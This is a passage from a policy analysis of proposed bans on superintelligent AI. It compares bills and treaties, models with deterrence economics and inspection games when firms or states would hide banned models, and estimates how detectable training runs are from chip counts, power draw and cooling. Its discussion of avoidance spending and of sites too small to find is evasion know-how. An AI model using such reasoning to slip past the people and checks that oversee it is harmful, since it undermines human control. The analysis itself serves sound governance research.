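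The pause on other advanced AI would last until the new department had set safety rules. After that, models outside the ban would fall under a licensing system, in which companies would submit plans before developing a covered model and get approval before deploying it. If a developer applies for approval and its model turns out to have one of the listed traits, the application could become evidence of a crime.

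The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could also order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties cover both reckless and deliberate violations, and they apply to certain company decision-makers and to people unconnected to any AI company.

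Companies that violated the bill would face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Tom's Guide reports that, under the bill as introduced, companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Either penalty could put a company out of business if its main asset is its models.

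### A developer that discovers its model is illegal

Suppose a company finishes training a model in 2025 and the Act takes effect in 2027. Some months later, the company's engineers connect the model to new software tools and find that it can design and run AI experiments with little help. The company broke no law by training the model. But the model now appears to have the first precursor trait, and the company possesses the model and uses it internally.

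The company could report the model to the department. For the company, the most promising part of the bill is the supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let it keep the rest of the model. However, neither the one-page summary nor the September announcement promises that a company asking for this help will avoid prosecution, and neither mentions a grace period, an amnesty or a lower penalty for companies that report themselves. Prosecutors might be lenient, but the company would have to confess before knowing whether they would be.

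Removal may also fail. A model that can do AI research is usually good at programming and mathematics in general, so it is hard to take away one ability and leave the rest. Developers can train a model to refuse certain work, but other people have often undone such training with a little fine-tuning. If the department decided that removal had not worked, the company would have revealed its secret and might still lose the model.

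A second option is to delete the weights and say nothing. This would end the possession, but not the company's liability for the time it had knowingly kept the model. Deletion could be a further offence, since federal law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. The public would be safer from that copy, but the department would not learn how the ability arose, whether other copies existed or which other developers might soon find the same thing.

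The company could also keep the model and not report what the engineers had found. It would go on earning whatever the model's research was worth, and the risk would depend on its chance of being caught. Dozens of employees might know about the finding, and any of them could report it.

A more cautious company might avoid this choice by never running the experiment. The bill's recklessness standard limits this tactic. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a developer that saw clear warning signs and refused to test would risk conviction. It would be harder to convict a developer that arranged its work so that nobody senior saw any warning signs. The department's monitoring could help if its inspectors ran the tests the company avoided.

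The people deciding whether to report a model may also have different interests from the company. A board might want to report it to try to save the firm, while the executive who approved its use risks 20 years in prison. That executive could claim the privilege against self-incrimination, as American gun owners have done against registration rules, but the company could not.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is in a different position, because they may not know that others have found a prohibited ability in it. They are therefore probably not reckless. Once the news is widely known, they could delete the file in a few seconds, but nobody could tell whether they had copied it first. The state would have little to gain from prosecuting people who did delete it, but the sponsors' summaries contain no assurance that those people would be safe from prosecution.

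### Limits on chips and training

A ban can instead apply to measurable quantities. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The paper drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each country would pass its own laws to enforce the treaty.

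The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Developers could do training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they reported them beforehand and accepted monitoring. People could keep using existing models that are considered safe.

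The draft treats chips differently from training runs. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how its owner used it. Most chip owners would have a reason to come forward, because they could keep a declared cluster and use it for permitted work. Sanders and Casar's possession offence gives the holder of a prohibited model no such reason.

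The 16-chip limit leaves some room for secret work. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. They could reach 10^23 in about ten weeks, though the treaty would require the developer to report a run of that size. A violator could go faster by secretly linking several small clusters. The treaty therefore also covers chip production, so that the coalition would know how many chips exist and could look for any that are missing.

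The draft treaty would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and research that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as better ways to train a model across scattered computers. Scher and his colleagues include this ban because more efficient algorithms would let a developer build a more capable model within the same limit. To enforce it, the coalition would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. But research is harder to track than hardware, because a small team can work out a new algorithm without a large data centre and may need few chips to test it.

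The treaty therefore also relies on intelligence services and whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect. Members would also have to share information about suspected violations and accept challenge inspections, which are visits to sites a country has not declared. Scher and his colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries had adopted it at the time of writing. They acknowledge that the political will for it did not exist, and that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. This risk grows with delay, as training gets cheaper.

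In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a ban on using more than 10^27 operations to train a model. That limit is a thousand times the one in the draft treaty. He would also cap the computing power used to run a model at 10^20 operations a second, about that of 100,000 H100s working at full speed. The second cap covers capability gains made after training.

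No known model had exceeded Aguirre's training limit when he published it, so no developer would have had to admit having one. A training run of that size is also hard to hide, since 100,000 chips at full speed would need about 116 days to finish it. But his limit would let developers build far stronger models than the treaty would, including by improving their algorithms. He also proposes controls built into chips, and strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer below the limit could still face that liability, so it might still have a reason to hide information about its system.

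### Two narrower bans

Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (S. 321) would ban AI based on its country of origin. He introduced it in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong reasoning model. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. It would also ban exports of American AI to China, along with much joint research and investment. The penalties come from export-control law, under which wilful violators can face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

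Hawley's bill prohibits "importation" but does not mention downloading or model weights, although some press reports said it would jail people for downloading DeepSeek. A court would have to decide whether importation includes copying a file from a foreign server. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a trade law on imported "articles" did not cover digital files. Hawley's bill refers instead to technology and intellectual property, terms that fit a digital file much better, so a prosecutor could reasonably argue that downloading counts as importation.

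S. 321 does not make possession a crime. Someone who downloaded Chinese weights before the ban took effect could keep them, and one American could presumably give a copy to another without importing anything. Copies downloaded before and after the ban would be identical, so a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as network records, to show that someone had imported one illegally. Holders would have little reason to admit when or where they got their copies.

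The British government has proposed a possession offence for a much narrower group of systems. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence would be five years. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and it was still before the House of Lords at the end of that year.

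The words "made or adapted" exclude a general image model that someone could merely misuse, so an ordinary developer has nothing to declare. A person who fine-tunes the same model on abusive images does commit the offence, and almost certainly knows it. A model does not become illegal when a stranger finds a new way to modify it, as it would have under Sanders and Casar's early wording.

The criminal law on child abuse images had made honest developers afraid to test their models, because finding out whether a model can produce such an image may require producing one, which is itself a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests. Without a defence of this kind, a company could truthfully say that the law had prevented it from finding out what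 its model could do. A ban on models that can help design weapons would need a similar exemption, since tests for that ability can also produce dangerous material.

### The case for a clear prohibition

Supporters of a ban can reply that a clear rule makes violations easier to recognise. If some large training runs are legal, an inspector who finds one must check who is running it, what permission they have and whether they have described it honestly. If every run above a certain size is illegal, the inspector only has to establish the run's size. Employees can also report violations more easily, because they don't need to know what the company told the regulator.

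This argument works well for the draft treaty's training limit and for Aguirre's. It works less well for the Sanders-Casar bill, since an inspector would have to judge whether a system can "greatly" accelerate research or deceive people. A data centre running a banned model can also look exactly like one running a permitted model. The argument doesn't address whether inspectors will find the run, which depends on its size and on how closely they monitor chips.

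Supporters also expect a ban to change how people in the industry behave. A company doing prohibited work could not openly advertise for staff, publish its results or raise money, and the Sanders-Casar bill would also make funding such work a crime. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among those who endorsed the bill. Employees who think their employer's main project is wrong are more likely to report it if it is also illegal, though a few endorsements are weak evidence of what most employees would do.

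The case of He Jiankui shows how a strong norm can work in science. In 2018 the Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. This went against Chinese guidelines and the views of most of his field. He had kept the work largely secret, and a Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics documents. Other scientists condemned him, and he went to prison for three years. The norm did not stop him, but it left him few people to work with openly, and the work was exposed because he wanted recognition for it. An AI company, by contrast, could profit from a secret model without ever announcing it.

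A national ban would not bind developers abroad. Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a pause of perhaps several years may be necessary, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but President Trump has told the United Nations that his government will "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

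Campaigners are also trying to start with national laws in other countries. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors and commit the government to start work on an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament, but private member's bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

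In the United States, Casar now wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Reason notes that his existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. Defining it would be difficult because developers already use AI for much of their ordinary programming. Banning all AI assistance with AI research would make nearly every developer a violator. If the bill banned only research done without human input, a company could keep one employee to approve the AI's decisions, and an inspector would have to find out whether that employee really made any decisions.

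## The economics of hiding: fines, inspections and self-reporting

A company deciding whether to hide a model must weigh the cost of obeying the rule against the penalty for breaking it, the chance of being caught and the cost of staying hidden. Economists have modelled this choice for tax evasion, pollution and price-fixing. In their models, a heavier fine can lead more companies to obey but make the remaining violators harder to catch.

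### Breaking a rule as a business decision

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) treated law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best alternative use of their time and money. If p is the chance of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and Y the income from the offence, the expected benefit is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U measures how much the person values a given amount of money.

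The rule is simpler for a company that cares only about average results. It breaks the law if b, its gain compared with obeying, is greater than the expected fine, p × f. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected punishment of $100 and so deters any offence worth less than that.

The authority can raise p × f by catching more offenders or by fining them more. Catching them takes inspectors, while a higher fine costs the state almost nothing. As *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* explains, Becker's argument implies that a regulator should set the highest possible fine and save money on detection. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment, although the two matter equally in the simple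 formula.

### Paying to stay hidden

In Becker's model, offenders cannot change their chance of getting caught. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) lets them spend money to reduce it, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not always the best one. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) states the general principle that a penalty discourages violations but also encourages those who still commit them to spend more on the cover-up. This avoidance spending is pure waste for society. For an AI company, it might include lawyers' fees, tighter secrecy and less efficient ways of working.

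A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. Let p0 be the chance of detection if the company makes no effort to hide, x its avoidance spending, and k a measure of how well that spending works. The chance of detection is then p0·e^(−kx), and the total cost of breaking the rule is:

x + p0·e^(−kx)·f

The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar in expected fines. This happens when k·p0·f·e^(−kx) = 1, which gives:

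x* = ln(k·p0·f) / k

At this level of spending, the chance of detection is 1/(k·f), the expected fine is 1/k, and the total cost is (1 + ln(k·p0·f)) / k. These results hold if k·p0·f is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar of avoidance spending reduces the expected fine by less than a dollar, and the company breaks the rule without hiding.

Suppose p0 is 50% and k is 0.1 when x is in millions of dollars, so each extra million removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real AI companies.

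| | Fine of $100 million | Fine of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine without hiding | $50 million | $500 million |
| Best avoidance spending | $16.1 million | $39.1 million |
| Chance of detection after hiding | 10% | 1% |
| Expected fine after hiding | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total cost of hiding | $26.1 million | $49.1 million |

Now suppose that applying for a licence costs the company $30 million, counting the paperwork and the risk of refusal. The company would hide under the lower fine, because hiding would be cheaper, and apply for the licence under the higher one. It would switch at a fine of about $148 million.

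The higher fine therefore deters this company, but it is much less effective than Becker's formula suggests, because multiplying the fine by ten does not double the total cost of hiding. A second company, whose licence would cost $60 million, hides under either fine, and the higher fine makes it ten times harder to find.

The second company may well have the more valuable project. Suppose the paperwork costs $10 million and the authority refuses one application in ten. For a project worth $200 million, the licence costs $30 million, including $20 million for the risk of refusal. For a project worth $1 billion, it costs $110 million. The owner of the $1 billion project would hide it despite a $1 billion fine. The owner would still hide it if getting caught also meant losing the project, because hiding would then cost about $56 million on average, which is less than the licence.

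Higher fines can also mislead the regulator about how well the rule is working. If 100 companies hide under the lower fine, the regulator catches about ten. If the higher fine persuades 80 of them to apply, the regulator will probably catch none of the other 20 and could easily conclude that everyone has obeyed. Stigler complained that agencies report their activity instead of their success. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, would tell the public that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, but neither number shows how many violations it missed.

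The example assumes that the company knows its chance of detection, cares only about its average outcome, keeps its gains if caught, and faces no extra punishment for the cover-up. It also assumes that spending more on hiding can always bring the chance of detection closer to zero. The last assumption is the least realistic, because employees may reveal what the company is hiding.

### Alternatives to a higher fine

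The authority could instead try to make detection more likely. In the example with the $100 million fine, suppose better monitoring let the authority catch every company that did not hide. The total cost of hiding would rise from $26.1 million to $33 million, so the company with the $30 million licence would apply. Doubling the fine would also lead this company to apply, but the chance of detecting a company that hid anyway would fall to 5%, whereas better monitoring would leave it at 10%.

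Making avoidance spending less effective works better than either. If k falls by half, the total cost of hiding rises to $38.3 million, and the chance of catching a company that still hides doubles to 20%. Sanchirico favours this approach. He argues that lying without getting caught probably takes at least as much work as detecting a lie, because the liar has to anticipate every witness and record that might contradict the story. Investigators can exploit this difficulty and the distrust among people keeping the same secret. For example, an inspector at an AI company could question engineers separately about the same training run.

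Sanchirico is more doubtful about punishing the cover-up itself. Such a penalty helps deter the original violation because it makes hiding riskier, but it gives people who hide anyway a reason to conceal the cover-up too. Convictions can also be hard to uphold on appeal. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions to the jury had defined the crime too broadly.

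Another option is to make the licence cheaper. If faster decisions and clearer standards cut its cost from $30 million to $25 million, the company would apply even with the lower fine.

Under a ban, a company compares the cost of hiding with the whole value of the project. Suppose the project is worth $100 million. If companies could not hide, a $200 million fine with a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If they can spend money to avoid detection, the fine would have to be about $162 billion. A ban on valuable AI projects therefore cannot rely on fines alone if hiding works as well as it does in this example.

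### Bankruptcy, prison and leaks

A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, so a $1 billion fine deters a start-up with $50 million no more than a $50 million fine does. In the example, hiding would cost the start-up about $19 million, so it would not pay $30 million for a licence, however large the fine. This is a particular problem for rules that cover small laboratories, and is a reason for legislators to consider penalties other than fines.

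Prison can deter people who have little money or whose employer would pay their fine. An executive who risks prison might refuse to start a project that would profit shareholders. But if the project has already begun, the same threat gives the executive a reason to conceal it.

Leaks limit how much a company can achieve by spending money on hiding a project. If each of 50 employees has an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39%. With 200 employees, it is about 87%. The company can reduce this risk by telling fewer people, but a large training run needs a sizeable team.

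Suppose that a 10% chance of a leak remains however much the company spends. Hiding from the $100 million fine then costs $33.9 million instead of $26.1 million, which is enough to make the company apply for the licence. Hiding from the $1 billion fine costs about $147 million, three times as much as before. High fines therefore work far better where insiders are likely to talk. Angelucci and Han point out that the law rarely offers leniency to employees who report wrongdoing, while leniency schemes for companies often protect the employees involved as well. An employee who took part may therefore be protected only if the company reports first.

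### Marginal deterrence

Penalties also affect how serious a violation people commit. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Marginal deterrence means setting a higher expected penalty for each more serious offence, so that offenders have a reason to stop at the lesser one. Stigler therefore wanted both the penalty and the chance of detection to rise with the size of the offence.

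The Sanders-Casar bill could fail this test. A company that illegally holds a model able to accelerate AI research already faces dissolution, so neither training a stronger model nor lying to an inspector would increase the company's own penalty, though individuals might face additional charges. The FRONTIER Act is closer to what Stigler recommended, because its daily penalties are far higher for defying an emergency order than for operating without a disclosure statement.

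In a study of price-fixing cartels, Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) describe how tougher punishment may lead to more serious crime. Offenders respond by spending more on avoiding detection, and the lower chance of detection can lead them to commit a more serious offence. An AI company that has already paid for a secret facility might similarly decide to train a larger model there than it had planned.

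Equal penalties can also push violators towards the violations that are hardest to detect. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers choose the kind of evasion the government is least likely to find, because the legal penalties are the same. If an AI law punished an undeclared data centre and a falsified capability report equally, companies would have a reason to falsify the report, because a data centre is hard to disguise.

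### Discounts for reporting oneself

A lower penalty for companies that report their own violations can reduce hiding without much loss of deterrence. Suppose a company that broke a rule faces a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine, which is an expected fine of $100 million. If the authority offers a certain fine of $99 million to companies that come forward, reporting is slightly cheaper on average than staying silent. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so the offer hardly encourages new violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of self-reporting: the authority saves money because it does not have to find the violators who report, and those violators face a certain penalty instead of a gamble.

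The discount for self-reporting has to be larger if companies can hide. In the example with the $100 million fine, the expected fine without hiding is $50 million, so an authority that ignored avoidance spending might offer a reduced fine of $49 million. The company would refuse, because hiding costs it only $26.1 million. Sanchirico describes a proposal by the economist Robert Innes to set the reduced fine just below the total cost of hiding, here at $26 million. The company would then report instead of wasting $16.1 million on avoiding detection.

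The authority would need to know how good each company is at hiding, and it usually doesn't. If avoidance spending works twice as well for a second company, hiding costs that company only $16.5 million, and it would reject the $26 million offer. An offer of $16 million would persuade both companies, but it would also make the violation $10 million cheaper for the first. Sanchirico concludes that even the best discount will leave some companies hiding. He also warns that a company might report a small violation to distract the authority from a large one, and notes that a disproportionate share of the violations disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency have been minor.

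Discounts work best for events that are already over, such as a leak of model weights. They are less useful when reporting would force the company to give up something valuable. Suppose a company holds a banned model worth $200 million. Reporting it would cost the company $200 million even if the authority charged no fine. If getting caught meant losing the model and paying the $100 million fine, hiding it would cost only about $37 million on average. An amnesty for banned models would therefore have to let holders keep some of the value or pay them for what they surrendered.

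Bad publicity can also discourage reporting. If it would cost the company $20 million in lost business, reporting the violation and paying a reduced fine of $26 million would cost $46 million in total. A company that hides the violation loses that business only if the authority finds out, so publicity raises the expected cost of hiding to only about $28 million. This is an argument for keeping some reports confidential, as long as the authority can still warn people who are in danger.

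### Inspection games

The chance of detection also depends on the inspector, who has a limited budget and reacts to what companies are likely to do. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector who checks whether someone is keeping a legal obligation that they may want to break. Both sides plan strategically. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the theory began with arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental monitoring.

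In the example below, an AI developer can save $30 million by operating without a licence, and an inspection costs the authority $2 million. The fine is $100 million. A violation does $50 million of harm if nobody inspects, and $10 million if an inspector stops it early. Each cell gives the authority's result first and the developer's second, in millions of dollars. The fine does not count as a gain for the authority.

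| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Authority does not inspect | 0, 0 | −50, 30 |
| Authority inspects | −2, 0 | −12, −70 |

No fixed pair of choices by the authority and the developer is stable. If the authority always inspects, the developer complies, and the authority then has no reason to spend money on inspections. Once it stops inspecting, the developer violates the rules, and inspections become worthwhile again.

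The solution is for each side to act unpredictably, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. The authority inspects 30% of the time, because the expected fine for a violation is then $30 million, the same amount the developer saves by violating. The developer violates 5% of the time, because an inspection then prevents an average of $2 million of harm, the same amount the inspection costs.

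If the fine rises to $1 billion, the authority needs to inspect only 3% of the time. It saves money on inspections, but the developer still violates 5% of the time. Cheaper inspections would reduce violations, because inspecting would be worthwhile even when violations were rare.

The authority can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. The mathematician von Stengel describes how an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a randomised strategy, as long as some inspections remain. If the authority in this example binds itself to inspect 31% of the time, the developer expects to lose $1 million by violating, so it complies. The authority then spends about $0.6 million on average, compared with an expected loss of $2.5 million in the mixed equilibrium. But it must keep inspecting even after years of finding nothing, when a legislature may want to cut its budget.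 A minimum inspection rate written into law would make the commitment more credible.

Inspections also have to find violations reliably. If an inspector who visits a violator finds the violation only a quarter of the time, the authority would have to inspect 120% of the time to deter the developer, which is impossible. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing, in which an inspector has to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence. An inspector who reacts to every suspicious result will therefore accuse some honest developers. Stigler pointed out that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because obeying the law then gives less protection from punishment.

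### The incentive not to test

A company can also avoid producing evidence. Sanchirico calls this "evidence non-creation" and describes employees who take fewer notes because the notes might later be used against them. Their team then forgets details and has to correct mistakes. An AI company that avoids testing its models for dangerous abilities similarly gives up useful information to avoid creating evidence, but other people suffer much of the resulting harm.

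Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's new model can help someone make a weapon, and that the law restricts any model known to have this ability. A thorough test costs $5 million and is always accurate. The restrictions would cost the company $100 million. If the company tests the model and obeys the law, its expected cost is $25 million: $5 million for the test and $20 million for the chance of restrictions.

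Suppose the company does not test, and there is a 10% chance that any dangerous ability later comes to light anyway, through an accident or an outside researcher, at a cost to the company of $300 million. Its expected cost is 20% × 10% × $300 million, or $6 million, which is less than the expected cost of testing. Testing the model and hiding a bad result would be worse for the company than not testing, since it would pay for the test and probably face a heavier penalty for acting knowingly.

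More generally, let q be the chance that the model has the ability, c the cost of the test and L the cost of the restrictions. Let s be the chance that an untested ability comes to light and D the resulting loss. The company tests voluntarily only if:

s × D > L + c/q

In the example, the left side is $30 million and the right side is $125 million. The later loss would have to exceed $1.25 billion to change the company's decision. A discount for companies that test and report would have to cut the cost of restrictions from $100 million to less than $5 million, which would leave the model almost unrestricted.

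A legal duty to test is more promising because a missing test is much easier to notice than an undiscovered ability. If the authority has a 90% chance of noticing the missing test and fines the company $50 million, the expected cost of not testing rises from $6 million to $51 million. The company would rather spend $25 million on testing.

However, the company might prefer a weak test. A $5 million test that finds the ability only one time in five has an expected cost of $13.8 million, because it usually lets the company avoid the restrictions. The duty therefore needs a minimum standard of testing, or testers the company does not control, such as the government testers in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

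The authority could also restrict every model until a test shows that it lacks the ability. The company would then lose $100 million by not testing, so it would want a test even without a fine. Drug approval creates the same incentive. This approach too depends on the quality of the test, and it would delay harmless models.

### Secret projects by states

No court can reliably fine a country for breaking an AI agreement, so the main penalty is that other countries may restart their own AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a simple model in which two sides race unless they have an agreement. A side that breaks the agreement gains a better chance of winning, but both sides lose the safety it gave them. An agreement is therefore most stable when it gives the first violator only a small head start and greatly reduces the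 risk of catastrophe. Almost immediate detection would help, because a violator would have only hours to gain a decisive advantage.

The earlier *To regulate or not* (2019) modelled the penalty as exclusion in one version of its race between developers. A developer that others catch cutting corners on safety loses its share of the benefits for several later rounds. Competitors gain from this, so they would have a reason to look for violations.

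Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a more detailed model of a secret AI project. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries that agree to pause AI development, with one of them about six months ahead. Each country can secretly resume work. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. The payoffs for each country, in arbitrary units, are:

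| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it in time, so a detection chance of about 32% is enough to make cheating unattractive. The threshold is this low because both countries value the pause. At that detection chance, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

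The leading country has to detect the lagging country's secret project before it catches up. In Gan's model, a secret project started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Available computing power doubles every six months, even while both countries obey the agreement, so a project that starts later advances faster. A project started in month 24 would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries would be the same.

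Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes more expensive than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Two countries with similar amounts of computing power have less time, since the one that is behind can catch up faster. These figures depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. An agreement that lets chips accumulate needs better monitoring every year, and this general result is more robust than the figures. Limiting chips as well would slow the growth in monitoring requirements.

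Gan's violators cannot spend money to delay detection, but real states could. If hiding halved the rate at which inspectors detect violations, the countries would need twice as much monitoring, which would double its cost. In Gan's example, the agreement would then fail from the start unless hiding was very expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. It recommends measures that would make violations far more expensive, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

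## How detectable are unlicensed training runs, data centres and models

An authority's chance of detecting an unlicensed AI project depends mainly on the project's physical size. A large training run fills a building with chips and uses as much electricity as a town, while the finished model fits on a portable drive. Researchers disagree most about how detectable sites with a few hundred to tens of thousands of chips are.

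### The physical size of a training run

The American bills apply above 10^26 operations. Researchers usually measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

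A developer who wants to finish in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) needs about 29,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. With a small allowance for cooling, 29,000 chips draw about 40 MW. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, so 29,000 would cost about $900 million.

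The same arithmetic gives the size of a run at each of the thresholds proposed so far.

| Training run (operations) | Where the threshold appears | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft treaty's ban | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | American bills | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's proposed ban | 290,000 | 400 MW |

A developer could use half as many chips and take twice as long, but a run that lasts several years may be out of date before it ends. Newer chips also need less electricity for the same work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the 40 MW run would need about 16 MW two years later.

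### What happens to a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates from models dated 2012 to 2023 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improves ninefold in about 25 months, or 16 to 44 months across the range.

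After a ninefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25. That run would take 3,200 H100s 100 days and draw 4.5 MW, or less than 2 MW with two years of chip improvements. The developer would not need to hide it from an American regulator, because it is far below the threshold. If legislators lowered the threshold to cover it, inspectors would have to find a much smaller site.

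Researchers disagree about whether the computing threshold for regulation should rise or fall over time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one that rises so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that it must fall, because dangerous abilities will need less and less computation. A rising threshold suits a rule about the leading developers and keeps the regulated sites large enough to find easily. If the rule is about a given level of danger, a falling threshold suits it better, but the rule would then extend to smaller sites that are harder to find.

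Open-weight models also weaken a training threshold, since someone who downloads a model does not have to train one. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the best open-weight models between about three months and a year behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and several leading Chinese companies publish their weights. They also point to two open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took only about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, below even the European threshold. An authority that controls large training runs but not the publication of weights may therefore gain only months.

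As data centres grow, a training run of a given size takes less time and becomes harder to detect, even at a known site. The largest AI sites now draw about a gigawatt, 25 times as much as the example run, so one of them could complete 10^26 operations, the American threshold, in about four days. An inspector would have to find out what the site was computing during those days. Belfield cites a forecast of a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which would need about 5 gigawatts. A run at the threshold would be one two-thousandth of that size.

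### Satellite images and electricity use

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what size each method of finding hidden chips stops working. They conclude that if nobody is trying to hide, an authority can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 MW. Smaller sites are much harder to find.

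Large sites are easier to detect mainly because of their cooling. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large water chillers. That is unusual for a building of this size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

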